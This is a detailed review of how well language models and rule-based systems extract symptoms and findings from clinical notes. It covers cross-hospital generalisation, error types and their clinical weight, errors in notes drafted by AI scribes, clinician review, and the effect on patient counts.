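In *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2024) annotated notes from several sources under one set of guidelines. About 54% of the medical problems in their test notes from UT Physicians, a Texas medical group, have a negating word attached, compared with about 19% in notes from the 2010 i2b2 collection. Templates with long lists of denials probably explain much of the gap, and they would raise the score of a system that is good at plain denials.

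Notes also vary in length and style. The hospital notes in that study's MIMIC-III test set average about 2,100 tokens. The Dutch primary care notes in *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms* average 63 tokens, and the researchers expected abbreviations, grammatical errors and missing information to cause trouble. Their best classifier had an average F1 of 0.74 across nine signs and symptoms, ranging from 0.56 to 0.87. It did worse on symptoms that doctors seldom record, such as chills (4.9% of notes) and confusion (3.1%). It also needed at least 800 annotated notes for training, a lot of work for a single clinic.

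A system's F1 is lower for rarer symptoms, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose a system flags a symptom in 92% of the notes that contain it and in 2% of the notes that don't. If 30% of the notes contain the symptom, F1 is 0.94. If only 3% do, 41% of the notes it flags are false alarms, and F1 is 0.72. A difference in how common cough is could therefore be enough to give the same system very different F1 scores at a lung clinic and a general practice.

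Some problems are specific to a language, such as the Japanese lists that end in a single "negative". Zhang and colleagues tested models on Chinese chief complaints and warn that their results may not hold for other languages, longer notes, or hospitals that document differently.

### Holding out whole institutions

Researchers usually test a system by dividing the notes at random into a development set and a test set. Yoshihara and colleagues also kept all of a patient's notes on the same side of the split. But they didn't split by clinic, and their notes came from only five clinics, where the median patient age ranged from about 1 to about 37 years. Their fine-tuned Gemma 2 model, with 27 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 0.906 across nine categories. That score estimates performance on new notes from the same five clinics, but clinicians at a sixth clinic might write notes in ways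 that weren't in the training data. Training on four clinics and testing on the fifth, with each clinic held out in turn, would better estimate performance at a new clinic.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.875 on the same notes with 18 examples in its prompt, and the physicians' hand-written rules scored 0.685. The examples and rules also came from the same clinics, so all three scores could be lower on notes from a new clinic.

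Developers should freeze every part of a system before they look at the new hospital's notes. This includes the prompt and its examples, and also parts that are easy to forget, such as the catalog of section headings, the list of words that trigger deletion and the code list. If someone adjusts the prompt after reading the system's errors on that hospital's notes, those notes have become development data, and the team needs different ones for the test.

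McMurry and colleagues tried 20 prompting strategies on each of four models, using 103 notes from the emergency department of a Boston children's hospital, and chose the best strategy for each model. They tested these choices on another 202 Boston notes. They then ran GPT-4, which had performed best, unchanged on 308 notes from 21 Indiana emergency departments. Its F1 was slightly higher there than in Boston (94.0% against 91.4%), although the Boston patients were all 21 or younger and the Indiana patients were of any age.

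This is good evidence that a prompt can carry over, but the conditions were favorable. Every patient had a COVID-19 diagnosis, and the researchers used an older program, cTAKES, to find notes with positive symptoms so that rare symptoms would occur often enough to score. Routine notes would have fewer positives and probably a lower F1. Symptoms in wording that cTAKES doesn't recognize may be underrepresented, and those are likely to be harder for an LLM too. The researchers scored by note, so the study didn't measure span errors.

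The Indiana score also pools about 15 notes from each of 21 departments. If 20 departments scored 95% and one scored 70%, the average would still be about 94%. Evaluators should report every site separately, even when the figures are rough, because a hospital deciding whether to install a system needs to know how bad the worst site was.

### One comparison across four sources

In a 2026 journal article, Hu and colleagues compared LLMs with BERT taggers on 1,588 notes. They trained on notes from UT Physicians, MTSamples and MIMIC-III, but not on the i2b2 notes. The systems had to find four types of entity (medical problems, tests, drugs and other treatments) and 16 types of modifier, such as negation, certainty, severity, body location and dosage.

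These are the exact-match F1 scores for LLaMA-3-70B, which Meta released in 2024 and the researchers fine-tuned, and for the BERT taggers:

| Test notes | Training notes from the same source | Entities: LLaMA | Entities: BERT | Modifiers: LLaMA | Modifiers: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT Physicians | 1,292 | 0.932 | 0.921 | 0.937 | 0.898 |
| MTSamples | 96 | 0.876 | 0.833 | 0.795 | 0.670 |
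| MIMIC-III | 25 | 0.855 | 0.810 | 0.858 | 0.808 |
| i2b2 | 0 | 0.872 | 0.798 | 0.744 | 0.703 |

LLaMA's scores on i2b2 notes were lower than on UT Physicians notes by 6 points for entities and 19 for modifiers, so attributes carried over much worse than spans. With relaxed matching, the losses were about 3 and 12 points, so boundary errors explain roughly half of the loss on entities but less than half of the loss on modifiers.

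LLaMA did about as well on entities in the i2b2 notes as on those in MTSamples and MIMIC-III, which it had seen in training, so the i2b2 notes were not especially hard. It did better on notes from UT Physicians, which supplied 91% of the training notes. The researchers also trained a LLaMA model on the 25 MIMIC-III notes alone. (The paper's text and tables disagree about which version it was.) That model's exact F1 on entities at UT Physicians was 0.76, compared with 0.93 for the fully trained model. A system seems to reach 0.93 after training on more than a thousand annotated notes from the same place, and few hospitals will have that many.

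The i2b2 test is also not fully independent, because one of the two hospital systems that supplied its notes, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, also produced the MIMIC notes. Twenty-five notes is very little training data, but performance might be a bit worse at a hospital with no connection to any of the sources.

It would be a mistake to read the 0.74 as a status error rate. In this study a modifier is a stretch of text. The model receives a sentence with one entity already tagged and has to mark the words that modify it, so for "No further intervention was done" it marks "No". In the schemes from earlier sections, the model chooses a label from a short list. Three differences follow:

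- Marking modifiers as text allows boundary errors. A model that marks "She denies" where the annotator marked "denies" loses an exact match, although anyone would conclude that the symptom is absent.
- A finding that is simply present has no status modifier, so a model gets no credit for leaving it alone. In a label scheme these are usually the easiest points.
- Only about a quarter of the i2b2 modifiers belong to medical problems. Most of the others describe tests and drugs, such as a lab value or a dose.

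The pooled score also depends on the mix of modifiers. Negations are about 23% of the modifiers at UT Physicians and 8% in the i2b2 notes. If negations are the easiest kind, as seems likely, the pooled score would be lower on the i2b2 notes even if the model handled each kind equally well in both places. Separate scores for negation and certainty would be more useful to someone extracting symptoms. The models also processed each sentence on its own, so they could not use a heading or an earlier "Denies" to work out a status.

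### What went wrong, and what the models cost

Hu and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter models missed fewer entities than the smaller LLaMA models but returned slightly more spurious ones. BERT made more errors of both kinds. The models rarely confused one entity type with another. The researchers also read 40 sentences from each source and estimated an annotation error rate of 7.5%. The models had found entities that the annotators missed.

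They report that BERT made fewer boundary errors than the LLMs, but the published scores suggest it made more. A system with many boundary errors should have a relaxed F1 well above its exact F1. On the i2b2 entities, the gap is 10 points for BERT and 6 for LLaMA-3-70B, and BERT's gap is also wider on the other three sources. The error analysis may have defined a boundary error differently.

The LLMs were much slower than BERT. On the i2b2 notes, LLaMA-3-70B took about 36 seconds per note on two high-end graphics processors, LLaMA-3-8B took about 7 seconds on one, and BERT took 1.6 seconds on one. A million such notes would take about 413, 78 and 19 days, respectively. Processing the 175 test notes used 0.81 kilowatt-hours of electricity with LLaMA-3-70B and 0.03 with BERT.

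The 8-billion-parameter model seems to offer many hospitals the best trade-off between accuracy and cost. Its exact F1 on i2b2 was 2 points below the largest model's for entities and less than 1 point below for modifiers. Hu and colleagues recommend BERT for hospitals with plenty of annotated notes and LLMs for those without. Fine-tuned LLMs also did better than taggers in the Japanese comparison, but it did not include a test on notes from an unfamiliar hospital.

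### A second doctor's notes

Error rates can rise when a system is run on a different doctor's notes. In *Comparison of rule- and large language model-based phenotype extraction from clinical notes*, Kaster, Hillis and colleagues (2025) extracted signs of neurofibromatosis type 1, a rare genetic disorder that affects many organs. They built one rule-based program and three LLM pipelines using one specialist's notes, then ran all four on a second specialist's notes. Before any changes to the systems, performance fell by 8.8% for the rules and by 4.4% to 5.1% for the LLMs.

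On the second doctor's notes, the LLMs' performance dropped less than the rules' did. After the researchers refined each system to fit that doctor's vocabulary, the rules outperformed the LLMs, as they had on the first doctor's notes.

The choice then depends on how many times a hospital is willing to do the adapting. *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing* estimates that its rules for describing how a disease behaves took about two months of full-time work and the GPT-4 prompt about a day, with similar results. A research group with one clinic and one disease might reasonably spend two months on rules, but a health system with dozens of departments probably would not.

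### Forty-six models on the same notes

Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, testing 46 models on 380 notes. The notes were 180 admission notes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and 200 discharge notes from Beth Israel Deaconess. For each note, a model had to say whether the patient had each of 29 conditions, such as hypertension, depression or weight loss. Each question had its own prompt, so each model gave 11,020 answers.

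The highest F1 was only about 72%. The table shows some of the larger models, with each family in order of release:

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 67.4% | 74.6% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.5% | 65.1% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.6% | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 69.0% | 75.4% | 72.1% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 68.5% | 76.7% | 72.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 58.4% | 80.9% | 67.9% |
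| GPT-4o | 64.4% | 78.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 66.2% | 78.5% | 71.8% |

Across all the open models, newer releases had higher precision, lower recall and higher F1. Larger models also had higher precision. But the trend for newer releases doesn't hold among the big models in the table. Llama 3.3 had lower precision and higher recall than Llama 3, and Qwen 2.5 was worse overall than Qwen 2. The best models from four companies scored so close to each other that the test itself may be partly limiting their scores.

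One medical student labeled the NIH notes and one first-year radiology resident labeled the Boston notes, and a senior radiologist only spot-checked the labels. Because each reader labeled only one hospital's notes, differences between the hospitals can't be separated from differences between the readers. The readers labeled anemia from blood loss in 1 of the 180 NIH patients and 53 of the 200 Boston patients. The two groups of patients were certainly different, but the readers may also have labeled differently. The prompt also didn't tell the models whether to count past conditions.

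Performance also varied a lot by condition. The Claude and GPT models had an F1 of about 93% on hypertension and 76% to 77% on drug abuse. The open models averaged 77% to 80% on hypertension and only 12% to 18% on drug abuse, though there were just nine cases of drug abuse. A hospital that wants to extract one finding should use the score for that finding, not the average.

Excluding unusable answers can distort a comparison between models. Mukherjee and colleagues left out missing answers and ones they couldn't interpret, which together made up 65% of one Qwen model's answers. That model's F1 was 58.7%, but would have been 5.4% if those answers had counted as wrong. For 42 of the 46 models, counting them as wrong would have made little difference.

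### Yes/no questions and longer lists

Models do better on narrow questions. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2026), Stanford researchers gave 12 models the latest clinic notes of 100 patients from a clinic for interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. Each model answered ten yes/no questions per note, and repeated the task ten times. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was right 97.5% of the time, while three specialists averaged 96.2%. Seven models were statistically indistinguishable from the specialists. The comparison slightly favors the specialists, because they also agreed on the reference answers.

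When choosing among seven types of lung disease, gpt-oss-120b was 91.1% accurate and the smaller gpt-oss-20b was 88.0% accurate. The drop from the yes/no questions may not be due entirely to the number of options, because the questions differed and the researchers had refined only the yes/no prompts. Still, the drop fits the review-of-systems results, in which models seldom chose the wrong status but more often chose the wrong one of 14 body systems.

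The published interval for the 97.5% is only 0.2 points either way, but it reflects how much the answers changed from run to run, not how much the result would change with another 100 patients. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives an interval of about 1 point either way, though answers about the same patient are probably not independent. The seven-way question had only 100 answers, and its interval is nearly 6 points either way.

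The hardest yes/no question was whether the patient's respiratory symptoms had progressed, which was also the question closest to symptom extraction. Most models answered it correctly 80% to 90% of the time. Some notes described a worse cough in the history but a "clinically stable" patient in the assessment, often because a doctor had copied old text forward. The specialists also disagreed about these notes. Every model except GPT-3.5 was nearly perfect on the question about sarcoidosis, which doctors usually confirm with a biopsy.

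In the same study, the researchers refined the prompts with GPT-4o until it answered every question correctly on ten practice notes, then used them unchanged with all the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 92.0%, worse than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 95.5%, and Google's then-new Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 90.6%. The researchers suspect that the newer models followed the strict "yes or no" instruction less well. Both might have done better with prompts written for them.

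### What newer models would change

Most published figures come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and some come from older ones. None of the studies in this section tested the strongest public models as of December 2026, which are GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. GPT-4o's error rate of 28% is therefore a poor estimate of what a hospital would get today.

The 2026 tests of newer models mostly score answers about patients rather than spans. *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* used GPT-5.2 (December 2025) to look for 17 kinds of neurological finding in 100 notes. Average recall was 0.921 and average precision was 0.734. The model missed 22 findings and returned 83 that were not in the reference. The researchers reviewed those 83 and found none that were clearly invented. They judged that 45 were probably right and that the human annotators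 had overlooked them. The other 38 included misread denials, old symptoms taken as current, and findings inferred from a patient's medicines.

Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, tested nine models on 508 questions about 68 Stanford patients, whose records had a median of 400 notes. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, included 78% of the facts in the reference answers. In a sample of 50 answers from various models, 99.2% of the facts were faithful to the record. Leaving facts out was therefore a much bigger problem than making them up. The 78% isn't directly comparable to the recall figures above because this task is harder than reading one note.

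*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) has models answer questions from patient records with one of four verdicts: yes, no, information lacking, or ambiguous. The results suggest that the remaining difficulty lies in the ambiguous cases. Sixteen recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, averaged 0.74 on the "yes" cases and 0.51 on the ambiguous ones. Opus 5 had the best overall score, 0.703, but also did worse on the ambiguous cases (0.667) than on the "yes" cases (0.762).

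These studies suggest that newer models invent far fewer findings, while omissions and unclear cases have improved more slowly. The clearest example is the heart and lung study by Bai and colleagues, in which gpt-oss-120b, a 2025 model, returned far fewer spurious findings than Llama 3.3, a 2024 model, but missed nearly as many. The newer model did better even with prompts written for the older one. The lung clinic's results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet show that this doesn't always happen.

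If the pattern holds for span and attribute errors, spurious entities should become rare first, while boundary errors and disagreements over body systems may persist.

Retesting takes fairly little work because the annotated notes can be reused. A hospital should run each new model on them twice, once with the old prompt and once with a prompt revised for the new model on separate development notes. The first run shows whether it is safe to swap the model and change nothing else, and the second shows how well the new model performs with a prompt revised for it. The hospital should keep the notes private so that they don't end up in a model's training data, and add recent ones from time to time. Cahoon and colleagues built their test so that a program can regenerate it from new records, and a version made from admissions two years later was about as hard as the original.

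## Judging what the errors do to one patient's record

The expected number of errors in a note is the error rate per entity times the number of entities. At GPT-4o's 2025 rates, a review of systems with 14 entities, say one for each body system, would have on average about 2.3 boundary errors, 1.3 missed findings, 0.6 wrong body systems, 0.3 invented findings and 0.25 wrong statuses.

An expectation of 0.25 means an average of one wrong status for every four such notes. If errors were independent, about 22% of notes would have at least one wrong status (1 − (1 − 6/341)¹⁴). By the same formula, about 75% would be missing at least one finding.

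Errors are probably not independent, because one misread "Denies" can cause a whole list of denied symptoms to be recorded as present. If wrong statuses always came in groups of three, the expected number per note would still be 0.25, but only about 8% of notes would have any, and most of those would have three.

The misses were clustered. One note, whose review of systems the pipeline cut short, accounts for 15 of GPT-4o's 32 missed entities. Without those 15, the expected number of misses falls from 1.3 to 0.7 per note. The average of 1.3 therefore describes few patients, because most lose one finding or none and an occasional patient loses nearly the whole section. Losing nearly the whole section does more damage, but it may be easier to notice, since a nearly empty review of systems looks odd and a list with one reversed symptom does not.

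### Weighting errors by consequence

The expected errors add up to about 4.8 per note, and nearly half are boundary errors. A plain total counts extracting "fever" instead of "fevers" the same as missing chest pain. One remedy is to give each kind of error its own weight.

The table below assumes that the patient reported 4 of the 14 symptoms and denied 10, that GPT-4o's errors fall evenly on both groups, and that every invented finding goes into the record as present. It also assumes that 30% of boundary errors lose something important, the share that the doctor in the Nejadgholi study did not fully accept. The weights are made up for illustration.

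| Error | Expected per note | Weight | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported symptom missed or recorded as denied | 0.45 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Denied or invented symptom recorded as present | 0.46 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Boundary error that loses information | 0.70 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Denied symptom missed | 0.94 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Wrong body system | 0.62 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Harmless difference in wording | 1.64 | 0 | 0 |

The first row has less than 10% of the errors but 46% of the total weight. Most of that weight comes from missed symptoms, so anyone who accepts these weights should work on misses first. Swapping the weights of 10 and 5 gives the second row 47% of the total and makes invented findings the more urgent problem.

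*ClinicalBench* leans toward the second choice. Its safety score starts at 1 and subtracts the average penalty per answer. The penalty is 2 for reporting an absent condition as present and 1 for any other wrong answer, on the reasoning that acting on a false condition is more dangerous than missing a real one. A system with 10 wrong answers out of 100, including four that report an absent condition as present, would score 1 − 14/100 = 0.86. *ClinicalBench* calls the value of 2 a reasonable default and leaves testing other values to future work.

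The argument that a false entry does more harm than an omission seems stronger for diagnoses than for symptoms. If the record wrongly lists chest pain, the doctor will probably ask about it, and the patient can correct the error. If the record omits chest pain the patient does have, nothing prompts the doctor to ask.

Some exceptions are serious. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, examined notes that AI products drafted from consultations. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Weights should therefore depend on the finding as well as the type of error.

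People and models also need written rules for judging importance. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) asked two leading models to grade how much the same details mattered. The models' agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.18). With a written rubric that defined critical, supporting and peripheral facts, kappa rose to 0.66, though the pair of models and the set of details also changed. Two clinicians later applied the rubric to separate samples of errors. They gave the same grade as the model graders for 25 of 32 errors and were never more than one grade away.

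The typical error looks more serious when a study leaves out minor ones. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 100 emergency visits. Of GPT-4's summaries, 47% omitted relevant information and 42% contained invented information. Yet the average potential for harm was 0.57 on a scale that goes up to 7, and only three errors scored 4 ("potential for permanent harm") or more. Fox and colleagues graded 476 of 617 errors as critical, but they had already filtered out candidates that looked minor.

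### When the note itself is wrong

All of these calculations treat the note as correct. If a system accurately extracts a false statement from the note, the extraction counts as correct, but the patient's record is still wrong.

Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, measured how often this might happen. Observers followed nine emergency medicine residents through 180 patient visits between 2016 and 2018 and recorded the conversations. The residents believed the study was about how they took histories and examined patients, so they had little reason to document more carefully than usual. The researchers compared the body systems listed in each written review of systems with those discussed in the recording.

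The median note documented 14 systems, and the median recording contained 5. Overall, the recordings supported 755 of 1,961 documented systems, or 38.5%.

Much of the gap came from physicians writing that all other systems were negative, or something equivalent. The researchers counted this phrase, which appeared in 97 of 177 notes, as documenting all 14 systems. When they counted only the systems that physicians had documented directly, the recordings supported 54.2% of them.

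Individual symptoms might be confirmed even less often, because a system counted as confirmed if the conversation touched on any symptom in it. The researchers also gave physicians the benefit of the doubt when a symptom could belong to several systems, assigning it in whichever way gave the highest count for the recording and the lowest for the note.

However, observers may have missed some conversations, and nine residents from one training program are a small sample. Three of the original twelve withdrew their data after learning the study's real purpose.

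Among patients with abdominal or genitourinary complaints, the observers could not confirm the documented physical examination of that region in 3 of 55 cases, compared with 27 of 33 for the ears, nose and throat. If the review of systems follows the same pattern, the unsupported denials are mostly about symptoms unrelated to the visit. That would make them less dangerous, but they could still mislead a later doctor investigating a different problem.

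An extraction system can make this worse by expanding "all other systems negative" into a separate denial for each remaining system, which turns one vague sentence into nine or ten specific statements, each linked to the note. It seems safer to store the sentence as a single entry. Evaluators should also decide whether their reference annotations expand it, since a model that follows the other convention would appear to miss or invent many findings.

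The US billing rules that encouraged such long lists have changed. They now require only a medically appropriate history, and the billing level of most visits depends on the complexity of the medical decisions or the time spent. An error in the review of systems is therefore unlikely to change the payment for a visit, unless someone uses the extracted symptoms to choose codes. The recordings predate the change, so notes may have become more accurate since, although templates tend to stay in use after the rules change.

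Even notes written with no billing pressure can differ from the conversation. To build their test, Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public research collections with transcripts of the conversations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. Some omissions were probably deliberate, since a good note is shorter than the conversation.

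### Notes drafted by AI scribes

LLMs increasingly draft the notes from which other LLMs extract findings. An ambient AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the clinician to check and sign. Both the drafting and the extraction can introduce errors, and a test that compares the extracted findings with the note will detect only the extraction errors.

For *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and got 565 notes. Some consultations were recordings of real clinicians with actors as patients, others came from a US research collection, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves. LLMs proposed 13,678 candidate errors in twelve separate passes over the notes. After a filter for importance, two more LLMs tried to refute each remaining candidate, and a third broke ties. This left 618 errors in 177 notes (31.3%). At least one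 omission appeared in 15.4% of the notes.

Several of the errors look like the ones an extraction system makes. In one consultation, the patient reported inflamed knees, the examination found swelling and redness, and the note recorded both as denied. Some notes documented negative histories that nobody had asked about, much as the emergency residents did. Two of the products also recorded examination findings for telephone calls, where no examination was possible.

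The headline rate depends on how strict the reviewer is. When Fox and colleagues checked the candidate errors from 115 notes again, review under strict instructions flagged 27.8% of the notes. Under a more lenient instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, the harsher reviewing model flagged 96.5%.

This makes it hard to compare studies. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in other audits, against 23.1% in this one. But physicians who rated 356 of their own AI drafts in a pilot found accidental omissions in 18%, close to the 15.4% here.

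The study had no clinician-written notes for the same consultations, so it doesn't show whether AI drafts are worse than what clinicians write. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* made that comparison for 18 pairs of notes. On a five-point scale, the AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). With only 18 pairs, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

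An AI scribe can also copy errors from the conversation it records into the note. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, two products carried 11 and 12 of 20 interpreter errors into the note. Of the 10 errors in which the interpreter mistranslated or left out the patient's words, one product carried 8 into the note and the other carried all 10. Someone reading only the note could not detect them.

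Another option is to skip the note and extract symptoms from the conversation. Davis, Durieux and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a benchmarking dataset for symptom detection using large language models*, built a test for this from 264 simulated medical interviews. They cut the transcripts into 3,085 short excerpts, and two people labeled each excerpt for 16 symptoms, with a third settling disagreements. Nine LLMs then did the same task with simple zero-shot prompts. Here are approximate counts for GPT-4.1, the best model overall, worked out from its published precision and recall:

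| Symptom | Excerpts that mention it | Missed | Falsely detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 983 | 370 | 70 |
| Cough | 707 | 140 | 10 |
| Shortness of breath | 520 | 190 | 30 |

Misses outnumbered false detections for almost every model on these three symptoms. Davis and colleagues name one exception, Llama 3.1 on cough, but their published scores suggest the exception was GPT-4.1 Nano. Llama 3.1 had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.80 on cough, so it had far more misses than false detections.

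Recall on shortness of breath ranged only from 0.61 to 0.68 across models of very different sizes, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters (0.66) did slightly better than GPT-4.1 (0.63). The larger models should have done better if ability were the main problem. The annotators and the prompt may instead have differed on what counts as a mention, for example when a doctor asks about a symptom and the patient's answer falls in the next excerpt. A better prompt might recover many of these misses. The interviews were simulated and mostly about respiratory problems, so real consultations could give different results.

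### Status errors and questions about the patient

People and programs use the findings in a patient's record to answer questions, so a wrong or missing status can produce a wrong answer. *ClinicalBench* tested this in May 2026 with 400 questions about 43 hospital patients. In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 answered from facts that a program had retrieved from the patient's notes, first without labels and then with each fact labeled by status and time.

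| Questions about | Number | Correct without labels | Correct with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied or absent findings | 110 | 66% | 89% |
| Uncertain findings | 40 | 38% | 53% |
| Family history | 30 | 43% | 50% |
| Conditional findings | 20 | 30% | 50% |
| Timing and change | 200 | 47% | 21% |

The labels raised accuracy by an average of 16 points across the four kinds of question that depend on status, or by 18.5 points with all 200 of those questions pooled. But they lowered accuracy on questions about timing by 26 points, so overall accuracy fell from 50.0% to 46.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. In some wrong answers, the model took "history of depression" to mean that the depression was over. When the program also used the type of question to choose which facts to retrieve, overall accuracy rose to 60.2%.

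The gain is probably real, but its size of 16 points is uncertain. A program scored the answers by looking for keywords, including "no", "denies" and "absent" for questions about denials. Labels such as "Absent: pneumonia" gave the model those words, so some of the gain may come from the wording of the answers. The emergency physician who built the system and wrote the paper checked a sample of the scores and agreed with the program on only 54%. The test also added the status and time labels together, so it can't separate their effects.

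The same check found that 56% of the reference answers were defective. Some were defective because the program that labeled the notes recorded "history of CHF" (congestive heart failure) as a resolved condition, while doctors usually mean that it is chronic. A doctor who asked such a system whether the patient still has heart failure could get a confident "no", with a link to a sentence that mentions heart failure.

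### What a reviewing clinician can catch

The usual safeguard is to have a clinician check the output. At GPT-4o's error rates, the clinician would need to correct about four spans and four labels in a review of systems with 14 entities.

But the reviewer doesn't know which items are wrong. To check everything, they have to look at 14 phrases and 28 labels, then reread the section for anything missing. A section of 65 words, the average in the 2026 review-of-systems study, takes perhaps 20 seconds to read, so checking one extracted list could easily take longer than reading the original. Extraction is more likely to save time on long records, which are also the least realistic to check in full. Nghiem and colleagues acknowledge that the error rates only approximate the effort and that practical trials should measure the time saved.

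There is less evidence on how many errors reviewers catch. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors, in which reviewing physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors. That is encouraging, but physicians in an experiment may read more carefully than physicians signing notes at the end of a clinic. Participants at a workshop held by the UK medicines regulator described a "reliance bias", in which clinicians check less as a product proves reliable. If so, reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors as the error rate falls, and the number of errors that reach the record might fall by less than expected.

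Clinicians' own reports aren't enough to judge what errors do to a patient's record. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians considered a scribe safe as long as they examined each note before submitting it. But the study relied on clinicians auditing their own notes, so its results would not include errors they overlooked.

People may also tend to agree with whatever a system shows them. Fox and colleagues asked two clinicians whether 46 proposed errors were genuine, and the clinicians said yes to 45, including 13 that the LLM reviewers had rejected. Those errors may all have been real, but Fox and colleagues note that the clinicians may tend to accept flags they are asked to check.

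A link from each extracted finding to its source makes checking faster, but it helps much more with some errors than with others:

| Error | What the reviewer finds by following the link |
|---|---|
| Boundary error | The full phrase, such as "darkening of the skin or eyes" |
| Invented finding | No matching text, unless the software has linked the entry to a different symptom |
| Wrong status | The word "Denies", if the link opens the whole sentence |
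| Wrong body system | Nothing new, because the heading is already on the screen |
| Denial that nobody asked about | A sentence that appears to support the entry |
| Missed finding | Nothing, because there is no entry to click |

How much of the note a link highlights can affect whether a reader catches a wrong status. If the note says "Denies chest pain, cough or dizziness", highlighting only "cough" would seem to confirm an entry that lists the cough as present. If the note records a denial of a symptom nobody asked about, only a recording or transcript of the visit would help the reader catch the error.

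Missed findings are the hardest to check, and at GPT-4o's rates they make up more than a quarter of all errors. Automated checkers also have trouble with them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues had LLMs score pairs of notes that differed by one error. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, eight versions of the checker scored 0.79 to 0.94 for additions or alterations and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

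The checker did better when asked to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both tended to fail when the missing fact also appeared somewhere else in the note.

The same approach could work for extraction, with the note in place of the transcript and the extracted list in place of the note. A second LLM pass would list every symptom in the note and check that each has an entry, although it might overlook the same symptoms as the first. More simply, the software can highlight every linked phrase in the note, so that a symptom without an entry stands out as plain text. It has to display the whole note, because if it showed only the section that the pipeline had passed to the model, the reviewer still wouldn't see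 the 15 entities that GPT-4o never received.

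## Judging what the errors do to counts and studies

If a model misses one patient's cough and wrongly records a cough for another, it has made two errors, but they cancel out in a count of how many patients have a cough. The accuracy of a count therefore depends on the balance between misses and false alarms, which changes with how common the symptom is.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

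Surveillance teams and researchers usually want one answer per patient: did this person have the symptom or not? Boundary errors rarely change that answer. Three measures describe how often it is right:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the symptom whom the system flags (the same as recall).
- *Specificity* is the share of patients without the symptom whom the system leaves unflagged.
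- *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who have the symptom (the same as precision).

Unlike for spans, specificity is easy to calculate here, because a hospital knows how many patients it has.

Here is an invented system with a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.98, applied to 10,000 patients:

| | True frequency 5% | True frequency 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the symptom | 500 | 3,000 |
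| Correctly flagged | 435 | 2,610 |
| Missed | 65 | 390 |
| Wrongly flagged | 190 | 140 |
| All flagged | 625 (6.25%) | 2,750 (27.5%) |
| Share of flagged patients without the symptom | 30% | 5% |

The same system overcounts the rare symptom by a quarter and undercounts the common one by 8%. Its misses and false alarms cancel when about 13% of patients have the symptom. If an outbreak pushed the rare symptom from 5% to 30% of patients, a sixfold rise, the system would report a 4.4-fold rise, which is enough to detect the outbreak. But if a researcher used the flags to recruit patients with the rare symptom, nearly a third of those flagged wouldn't have it.

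### Adding up a patient's notes

Most pipelines read one note at a time and then combine the answers with a rule, often one that flags the patient if any note is positive. Under that rule, a symptom missed in one note can still be caught in another. If a system misses a cough in 13% of the notes that mention it, and the misses are independent, it will miss all three mentions in a patient with three such notes only 0.2% of the time.

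False alarms instead add up across a patient's notes. If the system wrongly finds the symptom in 2% of notes, a patient without it has an 18% chance of at least one flag after 10 notes and a 64% chance after 50. These figures assume independent errors. A misleading sentence that doctors copy from note to note will cause the same error each time, so the real effects are probably smaller in both directions.

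*Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used the one-note rule to track the drug's side effects in 108 patients, who had a median of 148 notes each. To limit false alarms, the study counted a note only if two differently prompted copies of Claude Opus 4.6 both found the symptom in it.

Experts labeled 183 six-month windows for diarrhea and marked 47 positive. A keyword search caught 44 of the 47 but flagged 156 windows. The LLMs flagged 42 windows, of which 30 were correct. Their total was close to the experts' because 12 false alarms offset most of the 17 misses.

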